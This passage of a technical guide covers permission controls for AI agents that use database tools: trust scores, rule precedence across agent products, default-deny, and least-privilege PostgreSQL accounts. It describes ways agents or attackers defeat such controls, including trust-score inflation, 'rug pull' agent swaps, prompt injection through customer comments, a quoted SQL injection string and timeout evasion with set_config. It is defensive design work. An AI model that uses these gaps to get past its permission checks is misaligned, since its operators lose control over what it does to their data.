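| `db.query`, `db.list_deleted_rows`, `report.write` | Moderate | 400 | None |
| `db.update_rows`, `db.delete_rows` | High | 700 | At least 30 clean supervised calls to the same tool |
| `db.export_csv`, `message.send` | High | 700 | A person approves each call |
| `db.drop_table`, `db.truncate_table`, `sql.execute` | Critical | 900 | A person approves each call |
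| `backup.purge` | Critical | None is enough | No agent may call it |

The upper thresholds match those in Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, which associates scores of 700 or more with write access and sensitive data, and scores of 900 or more with full access. The guide's standard tier starts at 500, but the company uses 400 for everyday tools. If it used 500, one failed task on the first morning would stop a new agent from running queries.

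The further conditions come from the loss calculation. No agent will plausibly complete 75,000 supervised table deletions, so an agent with a high score may ask to drop a table but may never do so unattended. The export and message tools also need approval every time, because the company can't take back a leaked customer list.

When the company turns the table into rules, each minimum trust score has to name the tool it applies to. Microsoft's tutorial on trust monitoring includes a sample rule called "block-untrusted-writes", which denies a call if the agent's score is below 700. The condition tests only the score, so as written it would block an agent at 650 from reading as well as writing. And because the engine skips a condition when the field it tests is missing, the rule wouldn't block an agent with no score. The same sample allows agents at 900 or above "unconditionally" and gives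 that rule the highest priority, so a high enough score overrides the agent's role.

### What a good record leaves out

The most obvious objection to trust scores is that good conduct on one tool is weak evidence of good conduct on another. An agent that has run 10,000 correct queries has shown that it can write queries, but it may never have had to decide whether a table was safe to delete. Sato acknowledges that an agent with high scores may perform poorly in a new context, and recommends separate records for different kinds of work. The company applies the same principle by counting only calls to the same tool toward the 30 supervised calls.

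Separate records don't fully solve the problem, because the worst mistakes are rare and can be hard to count. For example, Sato's precision score falls when an agent has to reverse its earlier actions. If the agent permanently deletes the wrong data, there may be no reversal to record, so the score may not fall.

Agents can also earn a high score on easy work. In Microsoft's tutorial, every successful task produces the same signals, whether the agent counted yesterday's orders or repaired a damaged table. With the default weights and every component starting at the midpoint, a new agent goes from 500 to 700 after 21 successes in a row. If the application also records each authorised read as good security behaviour, nine successes are enough. If the agent that needed 21 successes then fails once, it loses about 19 points, which it can recover with six more easy tasks.

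Some components of trust scores have little to do with safety. Microsoft's scheme includes efficient use of resources, and Budzyn and colleagues include speed and the amount of text the model processes. An agent could gain points for working quickly and using few resources, even though a slower agent that double-checked each deletion would be safer. Sato gives extra weight to sessions with ten or more steps, which helps somewhat, but a long task can still be harmless. A company could reasonably use an overall score to choose between agents for routine work, but it should require direct evidence before letting an agent change production data.

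Even a record of 75,000 clean deletions also doesn't show that an agent will resist prompt injection if none of them involved an attacker. Attackers choose instructions because they work, so the agent's past error rate on ordinary requests doesn't predict how it will respond to them.

Shi and colleagues address this by lowering an agent's trust during a task according to where its information came from. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the company gives `db.delete_rows` a risk of 0.5 and the analyst agent a trust of 0.8. The safety margin is 1.6, above the required 1.2. If the agent then reads a customer's comment and the company multiplies its trust by 0.3 for untrusted text, the margin drops to 0.48 and the enforcement point denies the deletion.

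This works even if the software can't recognise the attack, because it only has to detect that outside text has entered the conversation. But almost any query on the orders table could return comments, so the agent would often be unable to make changes after its first query. The company could leave comments out of most query results, or start a new conversation for each change.

Watching for unusual behaviour is a weaker defence. Microsoft's scheme compares an agent's actions over the last hour with those of its previous 30 days and raises an alert if a measure of the difference exceeds 0.5. If an agent that had never dropped a table did so once among a hundred otherwise typical calls, the measure would reach only about 0.17, and any alert would come after the table had been dropped.

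An attacker may also plan from the start to exploit the trust score. Budzyn and colleagues describe a "rug pull", in which someone supplies a useful agent, waits for it to gain trust and then changes it. They recommend approving a specific version and checking each new one before use. Quadri's system takes a fingerprint of the agent's model, instructions and tools, and flags any change since approval. The company uses such a fingerprint to restart the count of supervised calls whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Legitimate updates also restart the count, which is a nuisance and another reason why a requirement of 75,000 trials is out of reach.

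### Automatic promotion or a person's decision

In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent's score can change its access automatically. The April post says new agents "earn their way up", and both versions of the thresholds work this way for ring 2. As Sato points out, a reliable agent may otherwise wait for a review that never happens. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, also supports promoting agents gradually through increasing levels of autonomy, with criteria and controls at each stage.

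Sato's proposal requires a person to approve every promotion, and companies cannot turn this requirement off. The software recommends a promotion for approval only if all five scores are high enough, each rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the agent has had no serious incident in the last 30 days. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and has not adopted it as one.

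The person's judgement matters because 20 sessions are weak evidence. Even if all 20 were error-free, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 14%. That might be good enough for an action staff can undo for $100, but not for one that could destroy a table. A reviewer can also consider what the sessions involved, which the count leaves out, but the review adds nothing if the reviewer approves every recommendation.

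Under Sato's draft, a company can use scores to control an agent's access, not just as advice. For example, it can write a rule that requires a judgement score of at least 0.80 before an agent changes how a network routes its traffic. The rule can limit or open access only within the authority that a person has already granted.

The draft is less convincing about demotions. A company may automate reductions in an agent's authority when the recommendation is advisory, but more urgent reductions always need a person's approval. An agent that has just committed a serious policy violation could therefore keep its authority until someone responds to the alert. A decaying score doesn't remove authority by itself either. In Sato's worked example, a booking agent's combined score falls from 0.87 to 0.71 after 45 days without work, but the agent keeps the higher level of authority it had earned. Microsoft's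 scheme, by contrast, automatically revokes an agent's credentials when its score falls below 300.

The company lets scores fall automatically but requires a person to approve any rise past 700 or 900. The difference is justified because the company may permanently lose data if the software wrongly promotes an agent, whereas a wrong demotion means it spends $20 on an unnecessary check.

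## Writing the rules: patterns, order of evaluation and defaults

The enforcement point can apply the company's minimum scores only after someone has written them as rules. Each rule has five parts:

- a name pattern, which determines the tools it covers
- an argument condition, which can narrow it to certain calls
- a list of roles
- a minimum trust score
- an effect, which is "allow", "ask" or "deny"

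For example, this rule lets an order-desk agent with a score of at least 700 delete rows from the orders table if a person approves:

```yaml
pattern: db.delete_*
when: {table: orders}
roles: [order-desk]
min_score: 700
effect: ask
```

Few published rule formats have all five parts. The policy language in *AGENTCAP* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing agents' calls, comes close. A grant can name a tool, an action and a resource, and set a minimum trust value, a time limit and a budget. The *Policy Engine* manual for ai-tool-guard, a programming library, describes rules that match tool names and can include a function that tests the caller's role.

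Support for argument conditions is uneven. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* documents the rules for Azure SRE Agent, which manages cloud systems. Those rules can test arguments only for tools that run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code ignores any rule in a settings file that tests an MCP tool's argument, though it accepts deny rules of that kind at launch. Docker's agent lets a rule test any argument by name, so it is the only one of the three where the `when` line above would work as a setting.

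Some formats also have no "ask" option. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), the draft rules for its Agent Governance Toolkit, lets a rule allow, deny, or allow and log. A separate setting requires human approval, but when it is on, the default checker denies every call. The toolkit's newer policy layer, described in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, adds an "escalate" verdict for calls that need approval.

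### A short evaluator

The company's evaluator takes a call and an agent and returns one of the three effects:

```text
decide(call, agent):
    tool = the registered tool with exactly this name
    if there is no such tool:  return DENY

    matching = every rule whose pattern fits tool.name
               and whose argument condition fits the call

    if a DENY rule in matching covers agent.role:  return DENY

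    if another rule in matching lists agent.role
       and agent.score >= the highest min_score in matching:
           if any rule in matching has effect ASK:  return ASK
           return ALLOW

    return DENY
```

If any step fails with an error, the enforcement point treats the result as DENY.

The evaluator collects every matching rule before it decides, and it uses the highest minimum score among them. Suppose one rule allows `db.*` with a minimum score of 400, and another asks for approval before `db.delete_*` with a minimum of 700. The evaluator refuses an agent with a score of 500 that tries to delete rows, because the higher minimum is 700. If it instead ignored rules whose minimum the agent didn't meet, it would ignore the "ask" rule and let that agent delete the rows without approval, while an agent with a score of 750 would have to wait for approval.

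### Matching names with wildcards

Most wildcard patterns work roughly as ai-tool-guard defines them. An asterisk matches any run of characters, including none, a question mark matches exactly one character, and a dot matches only a dot. The pattern must match the whole name. So `db.*` matches eight of the company's twelve tools, from `db.query` to `db.drop_table`, but not `sql.execute`. `db.delete_*` matches only `db.delete_rows`. It doesn't match `db.list_deleted_rows`, because that name doesn't begin with `db.delete_`.

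Regular expressions, another common way to write patterns, use the same characters differently from wildcards. A dot matches any character and an asterisk repeats whatever comes before it, so `db.*` also matches `dbquery` and `db_admin.reset`. Rules in the Agent Governance Toolkit can use regular expressions, so someone who copies a wildcard pattern into a regular-expression rule may unknowingly make it match more tools.

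Products also change the names of MCP tools before matching them. If the company's database server is called `db` and has a tool called `delete_rows`, Claude Code matches rules against `mcp__db__delete_rows`. In allow rules, it accepts wildcards only after a specific server's name. It skips broader allow rules like `mcp__*`, so nobody can accidentally approve every tool from every server. Deny and ask rules don't have this restriction.

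Google's *Policy engine*, which documents the rules for the command-line agent Gemini CLI, warns against underscores in server names. The software treats the first underscore after the `mcp_` prefix as the end of the server's name, so it would read `sales_db` as `sales`, and rules for `sales_db` could fail silently. Google recommends putting the server's name in a separate field.

### When several rules match

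Suppose the company had written only these three rules, in this order:

```text
allow  db.*
ask    db.delete_*
deny   db.drop_*
```

If a call to `db.delete_rows` matches both an "allow" rule and an "ask" rule, but no "deny" rule, Azure SRE Agent and Docker's agent run the deletion without a prompt, because they check "deny" rules first, then "allow", then "ask". Claude Code checks "ask" before "allow", so it prompts the user, even if the "allow" rule is more specific.

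In other systems, the order of the rules determines which one applies. ToolRegistry, a Python library, uses the first matching rule (*Permission System*), while OpenCode, a coding agent, uses the last (*Permissions*). The table shows the results for three tools, with names adjusted to each product and no special mode switched on.

| System | Which rule decides | `db.query` | `db.delete_rows` | `db.drop_table` |
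|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Runs | Runs | Denied |
| Docker's agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Runs | Runs | Denied |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Runs | Asks | Denied |
| ai-tool-guard | The strictest match | Runs | Asks | Denied |
| ToolRegistry | The first match in the list | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| OpenCode | The last match in the list | Runs | Asks | Denied |

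In the first-match system, the broad "allow" matches everything and the other two rules have no effect, so an agent can drop a table. Reversing the list fixes this for ToolRegistry, but the reversed list would let everything run in OpenCode. (Whatever the order, `db.truncate_table` runs in all six systems, because neither of the narrower patterns covers it.)

Gemini CLI and the Agent Governance Toolkit give each rule a priority number and apply the matching rule with the highest number. This makes it easy to write exceptions to both allow and deny rules, but you have to check every higher-numbered rule to know whether a denial holds.

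There is a reasonable case for letting "allow" override "ask". Microsoft explains that users can then skip approval for a tool they have already checked. People who must repeatedly approve the same harmless call may stop reading the prompts. Under Claude Code's order, users can exempt a checked tool only by rewriting the "ask" rule.

The company still uses the stricter order because adding an "allow" rule can then never remove a check that someone else put in place. If it had to use Azure or Docker, it could get the same result by replacing `db.*` with the exact names of the tools that may run unprompted. In its documentation, Docker similarly recommends narrowing or removing an "allow" rule wherever a call needs confirmation.

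### Who may loosen a rule

In a large organization, several people write rules for the same agent. An administrator sets some for everyone, a project team adds its own, and a user may change a setting for one conversation.

GitLab handles this most simply. Each project belongs to a group, and a project's rule for a tool can be as strict as the group's rule or stricter, but not looser. If the group requires approval for deletions, a project can ban them but can't let them run without approval.

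Azure SRE Agent works almost the other way round. Only an administrator can write "ask" and "deny" rules, which apply globally. Everyone else can only add "allow" rules, either for one custom agent or, for ordinary users, for one conversation. An "allow" rule can't override a global "deny", but it does override "ask", so any user can switch off an approval requirement in their own conversation. In autonomous mode, the software approves every "ask" automatically, so a global "ask" on `db.drop_table` would give no protection when an agent works overnight in that mode.

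In Azure, a hook can override any denial, even a global one. A hook is a script or model that evaluates a call before the rules apply, and if it returns "allow", the call runs. Only administrators can create hooks, and Microsoft says the software logs every override. These safeguards make the exception defensible, but an auditor who reads only the list of denials would miss it.

In Claude Code, a "deny" rule in any settings file overrides an "allow" rule in any other. A user's "deny" rule therefore blocks a call that the project allows, and vice versa. A project may come with rules that somebody else wrote. Claude Code applies a project's "allow" rules only after the user has agreed to trust the folder, but it applies "ask" and "deny" rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. Anthropic documents one exception to the precedence of "deny" rules. An extension called a mod can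 approve a call that a "deny" rule blocks, unless a company manages the machine's settings or the user has logged in with a business account.

Gemini CLI gives administrators' rules a higher base number than users' rules, so an administrator's lowest possible priority (5.000) outranks a user's highest (4.999). This protects the administrator's denials, but it also means that an administrator's "allow" overrides a denial that a user has added.

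The Agent Governance Toolkit lets each folder have its own policy file, and Microsoft's draft calls a parent folder's denials immutable. The engine drops any subfolder rule with the same name as a parent's denial, whatever the rule's priority. But it keeps rules with new names, sorts all the rules by priority and applies the first match. Followed literally, those steps would let a subfolder override a parent's denial of `db.drop_table` at priority 200 by adding a rule with a new name that allows it at priority 300. Elsewhere the draft says that a denial from any source blocks the action, so two programmers could both follow the draft and implement it differently. A subfolder can also set `inherit: false`, which drops all the parent's policies, including the denials. Anyone who can edit a subfolder's policy file may therefore be able to undo the company's rules.

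Joshi (2026) says in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that the software should decide refusals first, and that no later layer should turn a refusal or an "ask" into an "allow". This principle would rule out most of these exceptions, but it can be hard to implement. The program that inspired much of the paper failed the checklist item for it when Joshi checked. The company adopts the principle anyway. Teams may add denials and approval requirements to the company's rules, but only the people who maintain the central file may remove them.

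### When no rule matches or the check fails

No rule set covers every tool, because servers add new ones and people forget to list some of the old ones. The default determines what happens to an unlisted tool.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a service where companies write agent rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Strands Agents is a framework for building agents, with an add-on that connects it to Microsoft's toolkit.

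| System | What happens if no rule matches |
|---|---|
| AWS's Cedar policies | Deny |
| Strands Agents add-on | Deny |
| ToolRegistry | Deny, but allow everything if there is no policy at all |
| Docker's agent | Run read-only tools and ask about the rest, unless the user picks another mode |
| OpenCode | Ask, but a built-in rule already matches and allows nearly everything |
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Run, unless the tool's own settings require approval |
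| ai-tool-guard | Allow |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | Allow, unless the policy sets a different default |

GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about default permissions. Its table of defaults lists reads as allowed and writes and deletions as requiring approval, but a later sentence says that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". An administrator who wants to restrict deletions should set an explicit rule for them.

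Under default deny, agents can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule for it, but a refused call usually prompts a complaint within a day. Under default allow, a new tool that deletes customer records would work as soon as the server offered it, and the company might find out only after an agent had used it.

A missing policy can be harder to notice than a missing rule. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the Agent Governance Toolkit allows every action if no policy is loaded. In its example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard then shows the agent as "governed" even though the toolkit enforces nothing. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which every permitted action needs an explicit "allow".

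The toolkit is much more cautious about errors, and denies the call if the engine hits an unexpected one while evaluating a rule. The draft is less clear about rules kept in an outside policy service. Under one passage, failing to reach the service counts as an error, so the engine denies the call. Under another, the engine skips any service that returns an error and applies the default if they all do. That default is "allow" unless someone has changed it. Setting it to "deny" makes the result a denial under both readings. The newer ACS layer returns "deny" for any failure of its own.

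GitLab also fails closed. If its governance service has a persistent error, the agent gets no tools. This is safe, but it also stops the agent from reading, so an outage in the permission system takes the agent down for everyone who relies on it.

An "ask" can also fail if nobody is there to answer. Gemini CLI treats it as "deny" when running without a user, and ToolRegistry does the same if the developer hasn't connected a way to ask a person. Docker's agent has a "restricted" mode for unattended work. Unless a custom rule covers a call, this mode runs it if the agent classifies it as safe and otherwise denies it without asking. The company treats an unanswered "ask" as a refusal.

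### Hiding a tool or blocking the call

The software can enforce a denial by leaving the tool off the list that the model receives, or by showing the tool and refusing the call.

GitLab hides any tool set to "Always Deny" from the model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI also hide a tool if a rule denies every use of it. If the denial depends on the arguments, they leave the tool visible and block individual calls, because a model that can't see a tool can't make the permitted calls either.

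Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how much hiding helps. The study used 200 tasks in which a forbidden tool looked like the most useful one. In one of them, an agent that was supposed to do analytics received an urgent refund request from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and told it to override the access controls. Each of three models had to choose a tool under three conditions:

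| Condition | Share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| The model could see every tool | 48.5% to 68.5% |
| A prompt also listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest | 4.0% to 37.0% |
| The software showed only the permitted tools | 0% |

The 0% follows from the design, since the models could choose only from the list they received. The other rates are probably higher than they would be for current agents. Two of the models were small open ones and the third was Claude Haiku 4.5, and all three had to pick a tool even when the right answer was to pick none.

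Uppala also ran a version in which the models could decline to use a tool, with 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Qwen 2.5 7B declined 35% of the time when a prompt listed the rules and 86% of the time when the software hid the forbidden tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 99% of the time in both cases, which suggests that hiding matters less for better models. On legitimate requests, hiding tools instead of listing the rules in a prompt lowered Qwen's success rate from 60.7% to 48.6% but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 77.9% to 82.1%.

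Hiding a tool from the model can't replace checking permissions on each call. A model may produce the name of a tool that isn't on its list, by inventing it or copying it from an attacker's text, so Uppala's system checks permissions again when the call arrives. *Agentao* likewise treats a shorter tool list as a convenience and the permission engine as the boundary.

Blocking a tool call has some advantages over hiding the tool from the agent. Gemini CLI and the Strands add-on can return a reason with a refusal, so the agent can tell the user that deletion needs a person's help instead of saying it can't be done. A blocked call also leaves a record. If an agent that answers sales questions tries to drop a table, somebody should find out why, and they would have no attempt to investigate if the tool had been hidden.

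The company hides a tool when the agent's role can never use it, but still checks every call. It keeps a tool visible when only the agent's score blocks it, because scores change during the day and a refusal with a reason is more useful than a tool that appears and disappears.

### The company's rule set

The full set combines the minimum scores with the default and two denials that apply to everyone:

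```yaml
default: deny
rules:
  # Denials for every role
  - {pattern: "backup.*", roles: all, effect: deny}
  - {pattern: db.export_csv, when: {table: payroll}, roles: all, effect: deny}

  # One rule for each remaining tool
  - {pattern: db.describe_schema,   roles: [], min_score: 300, effect: allow}
  - {pattern: db.query,             roles: [], min_score: 400, effect: allow}
  - {pattern: db.list_deleted_rows, roles: [], min_score: 400, effect: allow}
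  - {pattern: report.write,         roles: [], min_score: 400, effect: allow}
  - {pattern: db.update_rows,       roles: [], min_score: 700, effect: allow, supervised: 30}
  - {pattern: db.delete_rows,       roles: [], min_score: 700, effect: allow, supervised: 30}
  - {pattern: db.export_csv,        roles: [], min_score: 700, effect: ask}
  - {pattern: message.send,         roles: [], min_score: 700, effect: ask}
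  - {pattern: db.drop_table,        roles: [], min_score: 900, effect: ask}
  - {pattern: db.truncate_table,    roles: [], min_score: 900, effect: ask}
  - {pattern: sql.execute,          roles: [], min_score: 900, effect: ask}
```

The only wildcard, `backup.*`, is in a denial. It covers `backup.purge` and any backup tool the company adds later, and at worst it blocks a harmless call. The other rules use exact names, so a new database tool gets no permissions by accident. The first line repeats the evaluator's last step, which denies unlisted calls, in case the company moves the rules to an engine that allows them.

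The extra field `supervised: 30` applies to the two tools that require a record of clean calls. Until an agent has made 30 clean calls with the same tool, the evaluator treats "allow" as "ask", so the agent can build its record through approved calls. An agent with a score of 720 and 12 clean deletions therefore needs approval for its next deletion, and an agent with a score of 650 can't delete rows at all.

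The role lists are empty because a tool's rating doesn't indicate whose job requires it. Until someone adds a role to a list, the evaluator denies every agent all twelve tools, whatever its score.

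## Scoping the data-analyst role

To decide which rules should list the data-analyst role, the company reviews a month of questions from staff. Nearly all of them involve finding the right table, running queries on it and putting the results in a report. Occasionally a manager wants the underlying rows in a spreadsheet or a finished report sent to somebody, but no one needs an analyst to change an order.

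The April post by mosiddi on Microsoft's toolkit includes a sample agent identity with a similar scope. The agent is named "data-analyst" and has two capabilities, `read:data` and `write:reports`.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats a role as the upper limit on what an agent may ever do. Each task gets only the tools it needs from within that limit. Agents in its example role, `DataReader`, can't write data or send messages even if their plans include such a step. The company uses the analyst role in the same way, so no request can add a tool that the role leaves out.

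### The decision for each tool

| Tool | Decision | Minimum score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `db.describe_schema` | Allow | 300 | The agent has to find the right table |
| `db.query` | Allow, up to 1,000 rows a call | 400 | Most questions need a query |
| `db.list_deleted_rows` | Allow | 400 | Recent deletions can explain why a total has changed |
| `report.write` | Allow, in the role's own folder only | 400 | Analysts write reports, but not in other teams' folders |
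| `db.export_csv` | Ask, up to 5,000 rows and no personal data | 700 | Managers sometimes need the rows, but not the customer list |
| `message.send` | Ask | 700 | A message can go to any address |
| `db.update_rows` | Deny | None is enough | The order desk corrects wrong values |
| `db.delete_rows` | Deny | None is enough | The order desk deletes bad orders |
| `db.drop_table` | Deny | None is enough | No analysis requires deleting a table |
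| `db.truncate_table` | Deny | None is enough | No analysis requires emptying a table |
| `backup.purge` | Deny | None is enough | No agent may delete backups |
| `sql.execute` | Deny | None is enough | It can do everything else the role excludes |

To put this into effect, the company adds `data-analyst` to the existing rules for `db.describe_schema`, `db.query`, `db.list_deleted_rows` and `message.send`. It then writes seven new rules:

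```yaml
- {pattern: report.write, when: {folder: analyst-reports}, roles: [data-analyst], min_score: 400, effect: allow}
- {pattern: db.export_csv, when: {table: "analyst.*", max_rows: 1-5000}, roles: [data-analyst], min_score: 700, effect: ask}
- {pattern: "db.update_*",   roles: [data-analyst], effect: deny}
- {pattern: "db.delete_*",   roles: [data-analyst], effect: deny}
- {pattern: "db.drop_*",     roles: [data-analyst], effect: deny}
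- {pattern: "db.truncate_*", roles: [data-analyst], effect: deny}
- {pattern: "sql.*",         roles: [data-analyst], effect: deny}
```

In the export rule, `analyst.*` stands for a set of database views that leave out customers' personal data. A view is a saved query that people can read like a table.

The default would refuse the denied tools anyway, but the explicit denials protect against later mistakes. If someone adds `data-analyst` to the role list for `db.delete_rows`, the evaluator still refuses the call because it checks denials first.

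A row limit on each call does little if an agent can make unlimited calls. The sample policy for an analyst in mosiddi's post allows 100 calls a minute. At that rate, an agent could read 100,000 rows a minute through `db.query` without anyone's approval, so the company also limits how many rows an agent can read in a day. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* warns against treating rate limits only as a way to control costs, because a prompt injection can trigger a large number of tool calls.

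An agent can also pack a whole table into one row, since SQL has functions that join many values into a single piece of text. The server therefore limits the size of each result as well as the number of rows.

Requiring approval for every message is a nuisance when the agent is only sending a report to the person who asked for it. The company could add a separate tool that replies only to that person, which wouldn't need approval.

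### Narrow tools in place of free SQL

`sql.execute` is convenient because it covers every request. Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases, has a similar tool for PostgreSQL, the database the company uses. The tool's documentation page, *postgres-execute-sql*, recommends it for developers' assistants with a person in the loop and advises against using it for production agents.

JetBrains' *AI Tools* describes four switches in the company's programming software that let agents read data, modify data, read schemas, or modify schemas without confirmation. Each switch applies to every database, so someone who turned on data modification to fix a test table would also let agents change live orders.

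Most of what analysts want from `sql.execute` is reading, which `db.query` already covers. Questions that come up every week can become fixed queries. With the Toolbox's *postgres-sql* tool, a developer writes the SQL in advance and leaves numbered gaps for the agent's values. A revenue query might look like this:

```sql
SELECT order_month, SUM(amount)
FROM analyst.orders
WHERE region = $1 AND order_year = $2
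GROUP BY order_month
```

The agent supplies a region and a year. If an attacker gets it to supply `North'; DROP TABLE orders; --` as the region, the database looks for a region with that name and finds none.

The Toolbox also has template parameters, which can fill in the name of a table or column. The software inserts these into the SQL before the database reads it, so an attacker can more easily inject a command. The documentation recommends using only ordinary parameters.

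Microsoft's SQL MCP Server gives agents seven tools for jobs such as reading, creating and deleting records. The server writes the SQL itself and doesn't accept SQL written by agents. An administrator decides what each role can do with each table and which columns the role can see, and can switch off the delete tool entirely.

Microsoft argues that the complex queries people most want from a model are also the most likely to contain subtle errors. This is a fair objection to `db.query` too, because a badly written query can produce a wrong revenue figure without breaking any permission rule. But analysts regularly need to combine tables in ways nobody has prepared for, so the company keeps `db.query` and uses fixed queries for the figures it relies on most, like monthly revenue.

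Some analyses take several steps, so the agent needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. The company can add a scratch tool that saves them in a temporary table. PostgreSQL deletes this table when the connection closes, so the agent never needs permission to delete it.

The server creates the empty temporary table itself and then fills it in a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database carries out as a unit. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks creating or dropping tables and changing rows in permanent tables, but it allows adding rows to a temporary table. The server also has to close the connection after each conversation, or the next user might find someone else's temporary tables.

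The scratch tool and each fixed query count as new tools, and each needs its own rating and rule before an agent can use it.

### Building the tools from a user's privileges

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BridgeScope*, generate narrow tools from the database privileges of the person the agent is working for. The researchers, at the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced the usual single SQL tool with one for each kind of command, such as `select`, `insert` and `update`. The rule for which tools an agent gets is:

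the agent gets the tool for action a if (a, o) ∈ Pᵤ for at least one object o

Pᵤ is the set of everything user u may do, written as pairs such as (delete, orders). An agent working for a user with read-only access therefore gets only `select`.

Permission on one table is enough to make a tool available, so the agent gets a `delete` tool even if its user may delete rows only from a test table. BridgeScope therefore also checks which tables a statement accesses before running it. When the agent looks up the database's structure, BridgeScope notes what the user may do with each table. Users can restrict the agent further, for example by hiding a salary table or blocking `drop`.

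Weng and colleagues compared BridgeScope with a standard PostgreSQL server with one unrestricted SQL tool, using agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 4. The test had 150 tasks that only read data and 150 that changed it. Accuracy was about the same with both servers, so splitting up the SQL tool didn't noticeably hurt the agents' performance.

When the user lacked the rights for a task, agents using BridgeScope stopped sooner and used 30% to 82% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The largest reduction came with Claude 4 when read-only users asked for changes. Its average use fell from 12,109 tokens to 2,194, because an agent with only a `select` tool could determine immediately that the change was impossible.

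These results are mostly about token use and accuracy. The paper reports that BridgeScope stopped every unauthorized operation the researchers tried, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or describe a determined attacker. The models tested are also old, and newer ones might waste fewer tokens on impossible tasks.

BridgeScope also has a `proxy` tool, which passes query results straight to another tool so that the language model doesn't have to read them. With it, agents could train a house-price model on a table of 20,000 rows. Agents using the standard server completed none of these training tasks because the table was too big for the language model to read. The company leaves `proxy` out because the enforcement point would receive a single call to `proxy` with the other tools named in its arguments, and would have to check each of those tools as well.

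The company also wants the agent to have fewer privileges than its user. Under BridgeScope, an agent working for a database administrator gets a `drop` tool unless the administrator remembers to block it.

### The matching database account

The enforcement point may have bugs, and a call may reach the database by another route. The company therefore gives the role its own database account with few privileges. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of part of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that a new table is normally open only to its owner and to superusers, who can do anything in the database. Other accounts need a grant, which can cover a table, a view or particular columns. The company sets up the analyst account like this:

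```sql
CREATE ROLE analyst_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA analyst TO analyst_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON analyst.orders, analyst.order_comments,
                analyst.refunds, analyst.deleted_rows TO analyst_agent;
ALTER ROLE analyst_agent SET statement_timeout = '30s';
```

The `analyst` schema is a named group of views. `analyst.orders` shows amounts, dates, products and regions, but no names or addresses. Customers' comments are in a separate view, so the agent reads text from outsiders only when it needs it to answer a question. The account needs no access to the underlying tables, because the database normally uses the view owner's rights to read them.

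The account also owns nothing. In PostgreSQL, the right to drop a table comes with ownership and can't be granted or revoked separately. If a developer had used the agent's login to create the sales tables, the agent could drop them.

The 30-second limit matches the default for a read-only SQL tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*. That tool also cuts off results at 10 MB and marks them as partial. PostgreSQL has no account setting that limits the number of rows returned, so the company's server stops fetching at the row limit and marks the result as incomplete for the agent. Otherwise the agent might add up the first 1,000 orders and report the total as the month's revenue.

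The time limit also needs a second check, because an account can change it for its own session. An agent can do this from inside a SELECT with PostgreSQL's `set_config` function. The server therefore times each query itself and cancels any that run too long.

### Why a read query can change data

A SELECT can call functions, and a function can do more than read. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, a function is "volatile" unless its author specifies otherwise, and a volatile function can do anything, including modifying the database. Suppose the company's developers have written a function named `cancel_order`. This query would then cancel an order:

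```sql
SELECT cancel_order(1042);
```

A SELECT statement can call a function that changes data, so checking that the statement begins with SELECT wouldn't block it. By default, every account can call a new function. A function normally runs with the caller's rights, so the analyst account couldn't use it to change the orders table. But a developer can set a function to run with its owner's rights, which is a common way to let ordinary accounts make one controlled change.

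The company removes everyone's default right to call its own functions and grants it back to the accounts that need it. It also changes the default for future functions, because otherwise everyone could call each new one. Similarly, JetBrains' switch for modifying data also covers changes made by calling routines.

The server also runs every analyst query in a read-only transaction, which blocks updates to permanent tables even when a function makes the update. The server has to start the transaction itself, because a session can override a read-only default set on the account. It also has to accept only one statement per call. Otherwise, the agent could end the read-only transaction with one statement and begin an ordinary one with the next.

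Read-only mode doesn't prevent all writes to disk, according to PostgreSQL's documentation. It also doesn't bind a function that opens a second connection to the database. The narrow grants are therefore the main protection.

### When the user's rights differ from the agent's

The agent works for people with different access rights. A regional manager may be allowed to see only northern orders, while the agent's analyst account can read orders from every region. If the company checked only the agent's rights, the manager could get the southern figures by asking the agent for them. Other users have rights the agent lacks, such as a database administrator who can drop tables.

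In both cases the company takes the intersection, meaning that the agent may do only what both the role and the user may do:

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ user's permissions

The manager gets only northern orders. The administrator can't drop a table through the agent, but can still log in to the database and do it directly. AWS likewise recommends authorizing every call using both the agent's identity and the identity of the user who started the task.

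*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that checks each call using an identity, role and trust level supplied by the agent's side of the system. The server should get these from the login instead, as the company's own enforcement point does.

Google's *AuthServices* describes how to take the user's identity from the login for fixed queries too. The Toolbox takes a value such as the user's email address from the sign-in token and uses it in place of whatever the model supplied. The agent can then request "my region's orders" but can't make the request as a different user.

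That doesn't work for `db.query`, where the agent writes the whole query. The company creates a separate analyst account for each region, with views that show only that region's orders, and the server chooses the account based on the user's login. Using the person's own database account would be simpler and would work for the regional manager. But for the administrator, it would give the agent a login that can drop tables, and only the enforcement point could stop the agent from dropping them.

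Scheduled reports run when no user is present, so the server uses the current rights of the person who scheduled the report. It stops running the report if that person leaves the company.

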